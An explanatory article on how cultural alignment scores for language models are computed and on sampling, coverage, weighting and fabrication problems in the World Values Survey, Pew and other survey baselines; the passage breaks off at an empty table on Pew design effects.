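# How reliable are the cross-national surveys used to score the cultural alignment of AI models?

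## What is a cultural alignment score, and which surveys stand behind it?

A cultural alignment score measures how closely the answers of a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, match those of a human population. Researchers compute these scores to find out whose values a model expresses. This matters because people in many countries now write, study and seek advice with the same few models, and a model whose answers resemble those of Finns may represent Jordanians poorly. The human answers almost always come from surveys that social scientists ran for other purposes, above all the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic project that has worked in more than 120 societies since 1981. The survey figures used for the comparison are called the baseline, and an error in them becomes an error in the score, even if the model answers consistently.

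Studies measure cultural alignment in much the same way. A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question from a survey and records either the option it picks or the probability it gives to each option. A prompt that names no country tests the model's default answers, while one that names a country tests how well the model can imitate or predict the people who live there. In both cases, the researcher then measures how far the model's answers are from those of people in a given country.

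The way a prompt names the country also affects the score. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models and varied the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the human answers was 0.336 when the prompt said the user came from the country, 0.313 when it told the model to answer as a person from that country, and 0.270 when it asked the model to predict such a person's answer. The human figures were the same in each case, so these differences came from the model's side. The discussion below turns to the human figures, starting with the scoring formulas, because the same survey error affects different formulas differently.

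### Distance between answer distributions

The most direct score compares the percentages for a model's answers with those for people's answers. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a dataset for this comparison called GlobalOpinionQA. It holds 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the answers people gave in many countries. The seventh wave of the WVS, conducted from 2017 to 2022, supplied 353 of the questions. The other 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys, which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, began in 2002. One Pew question asks whether the economic problems of Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's country, so it dates from around the euro crisis of the early 2010s.

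For each country *c* and question *q*, Durmus and colleagues take the share of respondents who chose option *o*:

$$P_c(o \mid q) = \frac{n_{o,c \mid q}}{n_{c \mid q}}$$

They set this beside the model's probability for the same option, $P_m(o \mid q)$, and average the similarity over the *n* questions:

$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\Big(1 - \mathrm{JS}\big(P_m(\cdot \mid q),\, P_c(\cdot \mid q)\big)\Big)$$

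JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it, one averages the two distributions option by option into a midpoint *M*, measures how far each lies from that midpoint, and takes a square root:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

With logarithms to base 2, identical distributions have a distance of 0 and distributions with no option in common a distance of 1.

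For example, one of the paper's questions asks for a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of respondents in the United States and 83.08 percent in Russia chose it. With all other answers grouped together, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model and the respondents is 0.45 for the United States and 0.78 for Russia. Subtracting each distance from 1 gives the model's scores on this question, 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. The full score averages many such figures. By default, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

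Comparing whole distributions has an advantage over comparing averages because it captures disagreement within a country. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a 73.9 percent probability to "morally unacceptable", while about 31 percent of Russians had given that answer. A score based on the most common answer or the mean could easily miss this kind of exaggeration.

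The formula includes a country on a question only if the survey has answers from that country, so two countries' scores can rest on different questions, some from different years. It also counts every respondent equally when it calculates a country's share. Survey organisations usually supply weights, numbers attached to each respondent that bring the sample's mix of ages, sexes and other characteristics closer to the population's, but the formula doesn't use them. Wedgwood and colleagues do apply the weights, so researchers can get two different baselines for the same WVS country from one data file.

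The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options. For a scale that runs from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" many researchers prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale one would have to move the answers to turn one distribution into the other. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, divide it by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1:

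$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(P_m, P_c)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of questions and $N_q$ the number of options. Suppose that a country's answers on a four-point scale split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the model's 20, 30, 30 and 20. The distance is half a step, the largest possible distance is three steps, and the score is 0.83. High values are the norm with this formula. Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.862 for GPT-5, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 a range from 0.786 against Egypt to 0.897 against the United States. The whole spread between the country that the model matches worst and one of those it matches best is about 0.11, so a baseline error of a few hundredths would not be small.

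### Distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised a chart to summarise the WVS and its European counterpart, the European Values Study (EVS). Sweden sits in one corner and Jordan near the opposite one. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Exploring the Unknown*, citing Inglehart and Welzel (2005), describes traditional societies as stressing religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and rejecting divorce and abortion. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and little tolerance of outsiders, to self-expression values, which put quality of life and personal freedom first.

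Ten survey items determine a country's position on the two axes. The vertical axis depends mainly on five of them: how important God is in respondents' lives, how justifiable they find abortion, how proud they are of their nationality, whether they think greater respect for authority would be good, and an autonomy index, which measures whether they favor teaching children independence and determination over obedience and religious faith. The horizontal axis depends mainly on the other five: happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, how justifiable respondents find homosexuality, and a post-materialist index. For this index, respondents pick two national goals out of four, and those who choose free speech and more say in government over order and stable prices count as post-materialists.

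The best-known use of the map for AI is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, a study that they later extended to models of 2024. Their baseline is the Integrated Values Surveys, a file that researchers make, as the European Values Study's *Building the IVS 1981-2022* sets out, by merging the trend files of the EVS and the WVS. Tao and colleagues took the surveys of 2005 to 2022, with 393,536 respondents in 112 countries and territories. They standardised the ten answers, so that each had the same mean and spread, and ran a principal component analysis, a method that finds the few weighted sums of the answers which capture most of the variation between respondents. A rotation of the result (varimax) then ties each item as far as possible to a single axis. Every respondent thus receives two component scores, PC1 and PC2, and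 fixed constants from the WVS Association stretch and shift these to the scale of the published map:

$$x = 1.81 \cdot \mathrm{PC1} + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot \mathrm{PC2} - 0.01$$

Tao and colleagues then took the mean of all respondents in each country and survey year, and averaged those yearly means to get one position per country. A country at 0.2 in a 2006 survey and 1.0 in a 2020 survey would appear at 0.6, a position that neither survey found. They kept repeated surveys because these record how a country's values change, but averaging across years removes that change from the target. Five countries, including Egypt, dropped out because at least one of the ten items had no valid answers there, leaving 107 countries.

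The models went through the same steps. Tao and colleagues put the ten questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models, with ten variants of the prompt for all but the oldest, projected the answers onto the map, and measured the straight-line distance to each country:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

For a model at (3.66, 0.18) and an invented country at (0.66, −1.07), the differences are 3 and 1.25, and the distance *d* is 3.25. Here a low distance means good alignment. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 4.10 from Jordan. When the prompt named the country, GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance to Finland grew to 2.43.

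The broad layout of the map has good support. Inglehart and Welzel predicted countries' positions in the surveys of 1999 to 2001 from national income, the make-up of the workforce, years of communist rule and a factor for each cultural zone. On average, the predicted and observed positions fell within a circle that covered less than 2 percent of the map. Random error alone would not match income and history this closely. But the zone factors came from earlier waves of the same surveys, so an error shared by all of a zone's countries in every wave would have made the predictions look more accurate. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls the relative positions of countries "astoundingly stable", but they could be stable even if the surveys contained the same errors in every wave.

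Small distances on the map are harder to interpret. In Tao and colleagues' analysis, the two components capture 39 percent of the variation in the ten answers, so a model can land exactly on a country's point and still answer several of the questions differently from most people there. Positions also depend on how researchers build the map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a country's position as a survey-weighted average, whereas Tao and colleagues mention weights for the component analysis and describe the country figures simply as means. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) rebuilt the map from country averages instead of individual answers, kept only the 88 countries with complete data, and applied the same constants. They put GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18), close to Tao and colleagues' average GPT position of (3.35,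 0.50), but the gap of 0.45 is more than twice the distance between GPT-4o and Finland in the original study.

### Correlation with country indices

Some researchers skip the individual answers and use a published index that gives each country one number per dimension. The usual choice is the set of scores that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede derived from questionnaires to employees of IBM, with dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Wedgwood and colleagues cite an assessment of ChatGPT against these dimensions by Cao and co-workers in 2023. A researcher prompts the model as a resident of each country in turn, computes an index value $m_c$ from its answers, and correlates these values with the published ones, $h_c$:

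$$r = \frac{\sum_c (m_c - \bar m)(h_c - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_c (m_c - \bar m)^2 \sum_c (h_c - \bar h)^2}}$$

If four countries have published scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the model yields 55, 50, 65 and 70, the correlation is 0.85. It would still be 0.85 if every one of the model's values were 20 points higher, because correlation measures the pattern across countries, not the level. But the data points are now countries, and there are few of them, so one error can change the result noticeably. If the first country's true score were 50 and the published 20 a mistake, the correlation with the true scores would be 0.96, so the mistake would have lowered the model's result by 0.11. With forty countries, a single mistake matters far less, although one that affects a whole region would still matter.

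### The main baselines

The sources of these figures differ more than their common use suggests. In the table, "effective" marks an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise as the actual one. National surveys usually draw people in clusters of neighbours and weight them afterwards. Both tend to reduce precision, so a survey normally needs more interviews than its effective sample size.

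| Baseline | Population | Typical size | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (WVS) | Residents aged 18 and over in private households | 1,200 effective per country in the latest wave; 1,000 in small countries, 1,500 in very large ones | 1981–2022, seven waves |
| European Values Study (EVS) | Adults aged 18 and over, in Europe | 1,200 effective per country in 2017; 1,000 in small countries | 1981–2017, five waves |
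| European Social Survey (ESS) | Residents aged 15 and over in private households | 1,500 effective per country; 800 in small countries | From 2002, about every two years |
| Pew Global Attitudes | Adults aged 18 and over | About 1,000 interviews per country | From 2002, most years |
| Hofstede | Employees of IBM | More than 110,000 questionnaires, very unevenly spread over countries | About 1967–1973 |
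| GLOBE | Middle managers in three industries | About 17,000 managers in 62 societies | Mid-1990s |
| Schwartz | Mostly schoolteachers and students | About 200 per sample | From 1988 |

The sample sizes given for the WVS and the EVS are requirements, and some surveys have fallen short of them. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned smaller samples in the latest wave, and the World Values Survey notes that it has accepted a few other small surveys in the past. Until 2012 it asked for 1,000 respondents, without the stricter requirement of an effective sample size. The same thresholds apply on the European side of the EVS/WVS joint dataset, which pools the rounds that began in 2017.

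The four large population surveys are designed to use probability samples, in which everyone on the organisers' list or map (the sampling frame) has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Hofstede, GLOBE and Schwartz instead looked for groups they could match across countries, so that teachers in Poland, for instance, could be compared with teachers in Japan. This was a reasonable way to compare countries, but a sample of managers or teachers is less informative about the general population, which is what an alignment score is usually meant to describe. The two groups of surveys overlap somewhat. For example, Schwartz's theory has also been applied to the general public, because the ESS includes a short version of his questionnaire, which Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz examined.

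### How AI researchers justify the baseline

Papers on alignment scores tend to give little space to the quality of the survey data they use as a baseline. Tao and colleagues refer to "nationally representative survey data" and call the Integrated Values Surveys the "ground truth". Their discussion lists two limitations, both about the models: the wording and language of the prompts, and the step from survey answers to everyday behaviour. Nguyen and Ahmad set out to test whether such measurements are valid, but their ratio of noise to signal includes only the model's variation across random seeds and prompt wordings. It leaves out error in the survey, which they also call the ground truth.

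Liu and colleagues write that having more than 1,000 questionnaires per country ensures that the data "reflects real human behavior to some extent". The qualification "to some extent" is fair, but a large sample reduces only chance variation and doesn't correct errors caused by a bad translation.

Even if a survey's full national sample is representative, a subset of it may not be. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, describe the latest WVS wave as a "globally representative sample" but evaluate their models on 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, also call the WVS nationally representative, but they are more open about this problem. They divide the respondents of three countries into 63 groups by sex, age and education, and concede that finer groups contain fewer people, "potentially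 yielding unstable reference distributions". For example, splitting a sample of 1,200 evenly into 21 groups leaves about 57 people in each.

Durmus and colleagues make the broadest admission, writing that by relying on Pew and the WVS they inherit all the assumptions and caveats of the social science behind those surveys. They also acknowledge that a national average hides disagreement within the country. They do not estimate the size of the resulting error.

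Such an estimate has to separate sampling error from non-sampling error, which the word "representative" blurs together. Sampling error arises because only some of the population was interviewed. If the same organisation had interviewed a different 1,200 people that week, the percentages would have been slightly different. The organisers can estimate the likely size of this error from the sample itself, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Non-sampling error covers everything else, including missed groups, refusals, wording, translation, the mode of interview and untruthful answers. Suppose that interviewers can reach 90 percent of a population, and that 60 percent of the people they can reach agree with a statement, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The true level of agreement is 56 percent, but the survey will report about 60 percent. A million interviews would make that figure more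 precise without correcting the error.

The term $P_c(o \mid q)$ contains both kinds of error, as does a country's point on the map or its index value. A researcher who treats any of these as the truth assumes that the respondents represent the country, that there were enough of them, that their answers still hold at the time of the test, that the question measured the same thing in every country, and that a country is the right unit to average over.

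## Who was interviewed, and who was left out?

Few countries have a public list of all their adults to draw names from. Most surveys therefore select people in stages, first regions and towns, then households, then one adult per household. Each stage can miss people. The WVS survey of Myanmar in early 2020 is a useful example because its technical report, the World Values Survey's *Wave 7*, describes every step.

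The organisers used the 2014 census as their sampling frame. They left out four of Myanmar's 15 states and regions, partly because of fighting and partly because small populations did not justify the time and cost. Late in the fieldwork, war in Rakhine State forced them to replace it with Tanintharyi, a region they had originally excluded. About 9 percent of adults lived in areas that the final survey did not cover.

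The organisers drew 37 townships at random from the remaining areas, with each township's chance of selection proportional to its population. They then drew 30 urban wards and 70 rural village tracts within these townships and planned 12 interviews in each. A village tract contains about five villages on average, but interviewers went only to the main one. People in the smaller villages had almost no chance of selection, even though the census had counted them.

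In each ward or village, the interviewer started at a landmark such as a school or a pagoda, followed a fixed walking rule and approached every third household. This random-route method needs no list of addresses, but it leaves more of the selection to the interviewer. Jabkowski and Kołczyńska (2020), in *Sampling and Fieldwork Practices in Europe*, warn that such routes do not closely approximate probability sampling. At the door, the interviewer listed the eligible adults and used a Kish grid, a table for picking one of them at random. Odd-numbered questionnaires were for men and even-numbered ones for women, so the final sample had 601 men and 599 women. If the chosen person refused, or nobody was at home after three attempts, the interviewer went on to a replacement household. This keeps the sample at its planned size, but it favours people who are often at home and willing to talk.

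Interviewers recorded 1,692 outcomes, of which 1,200 were complete interviews, and the organisers report a response rate of 70.9 percent. The 1,692 include 171 households without an eligible adult, which response rates normally exclude, and excluding them would raise the rate to 78.9 percent. But a household with only women also counted as ineligible when the next questionnaire required a man, so some of the 171 contained adults whom the survey should have represented.

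The organisers weighted the answers by region, sex, and urban or rural residence. The 66 men interviewed in urban Yangon represented about 1.6 million men, or 24,400 each, while each of the six men interviewed in the towns of Magway represented 29,700. The weights do not adjust for age or education, so if interviewers found too many older people at home, older people are still overrepresented in the weighted figures.

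The damage from any such gap depends on its size and on how different the missing people are. If a share *m* of the population is missing, the error in a percentage or an average is

$$m\,(\bar y_{\text{in}} - \bar y_{\text{out}})$$

where $\bar y_{\text{in}}$ is the result among people the survey can reach and $\bar y_{\text{out}}$ the result it would have found among the rest. In Myanmar, a difference of 30 percentage points between the covered and the excluded regions would shift the national figure by 2.7 points. Refusals can do more harm than missing provinces, simply because they are more common. If half of the people selected do not take part, a difference of only 10 points produces an error of 5.

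### What one wave contains

The World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 data-set* (2024) combines 102 national surveys from the latest waves of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They cover 92 countries and territories, because ten countries took part in both programmes. The official dates are 2017 to 2022, but the fieldwork table in *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from GESIS, the German archive that holds the European data, starts with Bolivia in January 2017 and ends with India in June and July 2023. India and Uzbekistan were added only in the final update of April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* (2024), so an alignment study that used an earlier release has no Indian respondents from this wave.

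Fieldwork took seven days in the Philippines and eight in Jordan, while Mongolia's ran from September 2019 to February 2021. Longer fieldwork gives interviewers more chances to find people who are rarely at home, as Jabkowski and Kołczyńska point out, but it can also be a sign of problems such as a shortage of interviewers.

In 56 of the 66 WVS surveys, all interviews were face to face, with a paper questionnaire or a computer. Australia, Japan and New Zealand sent the questionnaire by post, Canada surveyed people online, and the United States combined online and telephone interviews. The EVS normally interviews people in person for about an hour, but its *Methodology EVS 2017* allowed a mix of modes. Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands and Switzerland collected some answers online or by post.

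The survey mode affects who can take part. An interviewer can reach people who read poorly or have no internet connection, while a postal or online survey misses most of them. But some people may be more candid about homosexuality or religion when no stranger is listening. The mode also affects how many answers are usable. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, records that 216 of the 1,353 respondents in the Japanese file have no score on the post-materialist index. The code for a missing score covers people who ticked several answers on the postal form as well as other missing data. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) entry for Canada shows a valid score for all 4,018 respondents. The index is one of the ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, so a researcher who places Japan on the map has to drop 16 percent of the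 sample or fill in the missing scores.

Surveys can also exclude people by language. Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues state in *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2020) Cross-National Data-Set* that national teams should translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15 percent of the population. The Philippine team used seven languages, but Pakistan's survey was only in Urdu and Kenya's only in Swahili. Many people speak these as second languages, but those who speak them poorly are likely to be rural and to have had less schooling.

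India is the most serious case. The fieldwork table lists Hindi as the only language used in its 2023 survey. In the 2011 census, about 57 percent of Indians spoke Hindi as a first, second or third language. If the other 43 percent could not take part, and their views differed from Hindi speakers' by 10 points on some question, the Indian figure would be off by 4.3 points. The World Values Survey's *Study Description* for 2006–07 lists ten languages, including Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, and 18 states with 97 percent of the population. A model that seems closer to India in the 2023 survey than in the earlier one may therefore only be closer to Hindi speakers.

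### Missing regions and missing people

Coverage can also change from one wave to the next. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023) lists which of mainland China's 31 provincial units the WVS omitted. In 2007 it omitted eight, including Sichuan, Chongqing and Tianjin, and covered 85 percent of adults. Coverage rose to 92 percent in 2012 and 98 percent in 2018, when only Tibet and Xinjiang were missing and the sample had grown from 1,991 to 3,036. Some of the apparent change in Chinese values between 2007 and 2018 could therefore come from adding provinces. The missing 2 percent can hardly change a national average, but the baseline includes nobody from Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region.

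The 2007 survey's response rate also depends on how it is calculated. According to the IHSN catalogue, the organisers aimed for 2,873 people, drew 2,534 in the field and completed 1,991 interviews. They reported a response rate of 78.6 percent, based on the 2,534, but it would be 69.3 percent based on the original target. In *Multi-Project Assessments of Sample Quality in Cross-National Surveys*, Jabkowski, Cichocki and Kołczyńska (2023) call comparing reported response rates across projects "pointless" because survey teams define the rate so differently.

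New Zealand had a much better sampling frame than China or Myanmar. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland* describes a sample drawn from the electoral roll, on which all adult citizens and permanent residents must register by law. The roll lists people by name, so nobody had to choose a respondent at the door. It covers the whole country but leaves out temporary residents. The greater difficulty was getting people to reply. The organisers planned up to four mailings to each person and contacted several times as many people as they needed, yet doubted that they would reach their target of 1,200. They expected too many older respondents and too few young ones, and they give no response rate.

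According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia*, the sample included Crimea and Sevastopol, whose international status the report calls contested, but left out prisons, hospitals and military settlements. The organisers aimed for 1,800 interviews in 150 places, which had to include the 15 largest cities. Interviewers found households by walking a route and tried each at least three times. This report also gives no response rate, although the organisers compared the sample with the census and report a difference of 5 percent for sex and age groups.

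Some exclusions are trivial, such as South Korea's omission of Jeju Island, which has less than 1 percent of the population according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. Lebanon's gap was larger and less random. The association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon* reports that its household list covered 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households, and that the missing ones were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former security belt in the south. The southern suburbs are mostly Shia, so the gap could affect answers about religion and politics more than its size, 7.6 percent of households, suggests.

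In the Philippines, the World Values Survey's organisers deliberately sampled four areas equally rather than in proportion to their populations. The survey report describes 300 interviews in each area, including Metro Manila, which has about an eighth of the country's people but supplied a quarter of the respondents. Weights can easily correct this, but in a baseline computed without them, as in Durmus and colleagues' formula, each Manila resident counts about twice as much as they should.

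### Pew's polls and the European Social Survey

Pew's international surveys have similar problems. Pew usually interviews by telephone in rich countries and face to face in poorer ones. Pew Research Center's *India Survey Methods* (2014) reports 2,464 face-to-face interviews in eight languages for a poll of India in the winter of 2013–14. The poll covered about 91 percent of adults, living in Delhi and 15 of the 17 most populous states, and excluded Kerala and Assam. Pew allocated 1,876 interviews in proportion to population and added 588 in cities, so here too an unweighted average gives city dwellers too much influence.

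Pew's later survey of religion in India was far larger. Pew Research Center's *How Indians View Gender Roles in Families and Society* (2022) reports 29,999 interviews in 26 states and three union territories between November 2019 and March 2020. Pew deliberately interviewed extra members of small religious groups. Sikhs, for example, made up 6 percent of the sample (1,782 people) but less than 2 percent of the population. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains that the weights first correct for each person's chance of selection, then for unwillingness to take part, and finally match the sample to the 2011 census, which was eight years old when interviewing began but still the most recent available.

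The European Social Survey (ESS) has the strictest rules of the main programmes. *Overview of the key characteristics of the selected surveys and their questionnaires* lists "strict random probability methods" as the ESS's requirement, whereas the entry for the 2010–2014 World Values Survey (WVS) reads "Sampling depending on country". In the IHSN catalogue, the WVS describes a full probability sample as only "preferable" for its latest wave. ESS interviewers may not replace people who refuse or are out, and in a typical round half of its national surveys have taken at least 16 weeks. The ESS also publishes more about its failures. Its *ESS7 quality matrix* (2023) reports response rates, noncontact rates and signs of nonresponse bias for each country.

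Jabkowski and Kołczyńska compared the documentation of 1,537 European surveys from five programmes. The table gives their results for four of the programmes, including the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), an academic project with a new topic each year, and the Eurobarometer, the European Union's own opinion poll. In a quota sample (first row), interviewers look for set numbers of, say, young women and older men, but choose the individuals themselves. The documentation score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the essential information the organisers published.

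| Practice | ESS, 2002–2016 | EVS, 1981–2008 | ISSP, 1985–2015 | Eurobarometer, 2004–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota samples | None | 48.0% | 2.4% | None |
| Random-route samples | 8.6% | 15.7% | 8.6% | 100% |
| Replacement of respondents allowed | None | 17.9% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Checks on interviewers' work documented | 96.5% | 55.4% | 58.0% | None |
| Documentation score | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

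The 48 percent figure for the EVS matters to anyone who uses the long series of the Integrated Values Surveys, because most of the quota samples come from the early waves. In a quota sample, nobody can know how likely a given person was to be selected, so the usual margins of error aren't justified. The share of EVS surveys that used replacements may also be higher than 17.9 percent, because the documentation for 42 of the 112 surveys doesn't record whether they did.

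Even careful organisers are finding it harder to get people to respond. The median response rate in the ISSP fell from about 80 percent in the early 1990s to around 45 percent in 2015, and refusals rose in all the programmes that published refusal figures. Lower response rates leave more room for error if people who refuse think differently from those who take part. They don't prove that the answers became less accurate, because the two groups may think much alike.

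### How biased are the samples?

Researchers can seldom observe the opinions of people who did not respond, so they test samples on facts they already know. They can compare the sample with official statistics, for example on the share of women. Kohlerused another test in 2007 to compare survey programmes, and it needs no outside data. In households of one man and one woman living as a couple, half of the people are women, so if interviewers select one person from each at random, about half of those respondents should be women. A large deviation suggests that interviewers interviewed whoever opened the door, or that one sex refused more often.

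Jabkowski and colleagues applied this test to 1,125 European surveys from the ESS, the ISSP, the Eurobarometer and the European Quality of Life Survey. They divided the deviation by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{|\hat p - 0.5|}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of women among the *n* respondents who live in such couples. With 180 women among 300 respondents, the result is 3.46. If selection is random, only 5 percent of surveys should have values above 1.96, but about a quarter reached roughly that level or higher. The authors stress that the other three quarters showed no significant bias, but a couples subsample is small, so the test can easily miss a moderate bias.

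The worst results came from the ESS, despite its strict rules. In Slovakia, the bias was below 1 in the second and third rounds, when the organisers drew names from the national register of citizens. In the fourth round they switched to households that fieldworkers had listed on the ground, and the bias jumped to 11.16 and stayed above 10 for the next two rounds. In a subsample of 400, a bias of 11.16 would mean that one sex made up 78 percent of the respondents. The bias in Hungary's ISSP surveys also rose, from insignificant levels to about 4.6, after they switched from a register of persons to household samples. The ISSP's postal surveys in France and the Netherlands also did badly, probably because household members decided among themselves who would fill in the form.

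These cases suggest that selecting a person within the household is a weak spot, and many WVS surveys depend on this step. The couples test might not reveal the problem in those surveys. In Myanmar, interviewers alternated between men and women, and the Philippine sample contains exactly 600 of each. Such samples will look balanced even if interviewers consistently picked whichever man or woman was at home.

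Neither audit includes the WVS, and only the earlier one includes the EVS. Jabkowski and Kołczyńska add that European surveys tend to be better than cross-national surveys elsewhere. Their results are therefore more likely to understate than overstate the problems in a worldwide baseline. Ortmanns and Schneider (2016) judged samples by education rather than sex. Jabkowski and colleagues cite their study alongside Kohler's, and both studies found systematic differences in quality between survey programmes. Education is probably the more relevant test for values, since people with more schooling often differ from others on religion, authority and sexual morality.

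Weighting removes only part of the bias. Jabkowski and colleagues found that weights which match a sample to known population totals reduced the bias relative to official figures by an average of 2.0 points in the ESS and 2.7 in the ISSP, measured in standard errors as in the formula above. On the couples test, the same weights reduced the bias by only 0.37 and 0.18. The larger reductions against official figures are almost automatic, because nearly all such weights adjust for sex. That adjustment corrects the number of women without making the women in the sample more typical.

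Suppose that half of a country's adults are under 40, and that 60 percent of them find divorce justifiable, compared with 40 percent of older people. The true national figure is 50 percent. If people under 40 make up only 30 percent of the sample, the unweighted result is 46 percent, and weighting by age corrects it to 50. But if the young people whom interviewers find at home are more traditional than the rest, and only half of them find divorce justifiable, the survey yields 43 percent without weights and 45 percent with them, so weighting removes two of the seven points of error.

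Some survey files have no weights, including 132 of the 339 ISSP surveys in the audit. Jabkowski and colleagues also cite a review of 1,721 surveys worldwide. Of these, 1,035 came with weights, but for 260 of the weighted surveys the reviewers could not work out what the weights corrected.

### Fabricated interviews

All of this assumes that the interviews took place. An interviewer working far from the office with a daily target may be tempted to invent some or all of the answers, so organisers use checks to prevent this. In Myanmar, staff listened to randomly recorded interviews and checked at least 30 percent of each interviewer's work. In Russia, supervisors called back or revisited respondents to check 20 percent of the work. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Serbia* mentions trained interviewers, about two thirds of them undergraduates, supervised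 by the principal investigator.

Researchers who have only the finished data file can check for fabricated interviews by looking for respondents whose answers are suspiciously similar, since copying an old interview is easier than inventing a new one. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins (2016) compared each respondent with all others in the same survey and recorded the closest match. They treated a match on more than 85 percent of the questions as a warning sign, and judged that a survey probably contained substantial fabrication if more than 5 percent of its respondents had such a match. Nearly one in five of the 1,008 national surveys they examined exceeded that 5 percent threshold.

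Simmons, Mercer and colleagues at Pew disputed the method the same year in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, arguing that honest respondents' answers can also match closely. This is more likely if a survey has few questions, few answer options or many respondents, or if the population largely agrees. For example, if 95 percent of people choose the same answer to each two-option question, two honest respondents will agree on 90.5 percent of the questions on average. A fixed cut-off of 85 percent could therefore flag honest interviews as fraudulent in a religious country if the survey has a long block of questions about God and prayer.

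The objection is sound, so "one in five" is not a reliable estimate of how many surveys contain invented data. The flagged surveys may still contain some, because two identical sets of answers to a long questionnaire, both from the same interviewer on the same day, would be hard to explain innocently. Near-duplicates remain a reason to investigate a survey, but there is no agreed figure for how common fabrication is. Copied interviews would matter most for alignment scores that compare whole distributions, because they repeat some people's answers and the percentages are then based on fewer real respondents.

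## How much error comes from sample size?

Even if nobody refused and every interviewer were honest, 1,000 respondents would give slightly different figures from the whole population. The standard error describes the typical size of this sampling error. For the mean answer to a question it is

$$SE(\bar y) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and *n* is the number of respondents. For the share *p* who chose a particular option, it is

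$$SE(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95 percent of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the population's, a distance pollsters call the margin of error. Halving it takes four times as many interviews. The size of the country hardly matters, so 1,000 interviews measure opinion about as precisely in India as in Iceland, provided that opinions vary equally in both.

### Clustering and weighting

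These formulas assume that the organisers drew each respondent independently and that everyone counts equally. But neighbours tend to think alike, so the twelfth interview in a village adds less information than the first. If interviewers talk to *b* people in each place, and the answers of people in the same place have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

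$$1 + (b-1)\rho$$

With 12 interviews per place, as in Myanmar, and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.55, so 1,200 interviews are as precise as about 770 independent ones. The correlation might be 0.2 for a question about religion in a country where most villages have a single faith. The factor would then be 3.2, and the effective sample size would be only 375.

Weighting also costs precision, because the result depends more heavily on some people than on others. With weights *w*, the effective sample size is approximately

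$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the effective sample size is 800. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares language models with public opinion in Asia, applies the survey weights. This improves the mix of respondents but reduces the effective sample size.

The design effect combines both influences. It is the variance of the actual survey divided by that of a simple random sample with the same number of interviews. The effective sample size is *n* divided by the design effect, and the standard error of a mean becomes

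$$SE(\bar y) = s\sqrt{\frac{\text{deff}}{n}}$$

Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) lists design effects for its early 2025 polls, from 1.21 in Australia to 3.20 in India. The effective sample sizes in this table are the number of interviews divided by the design effect.

| Pew poll, 2025 | Interviews | Design effect | Effective size | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
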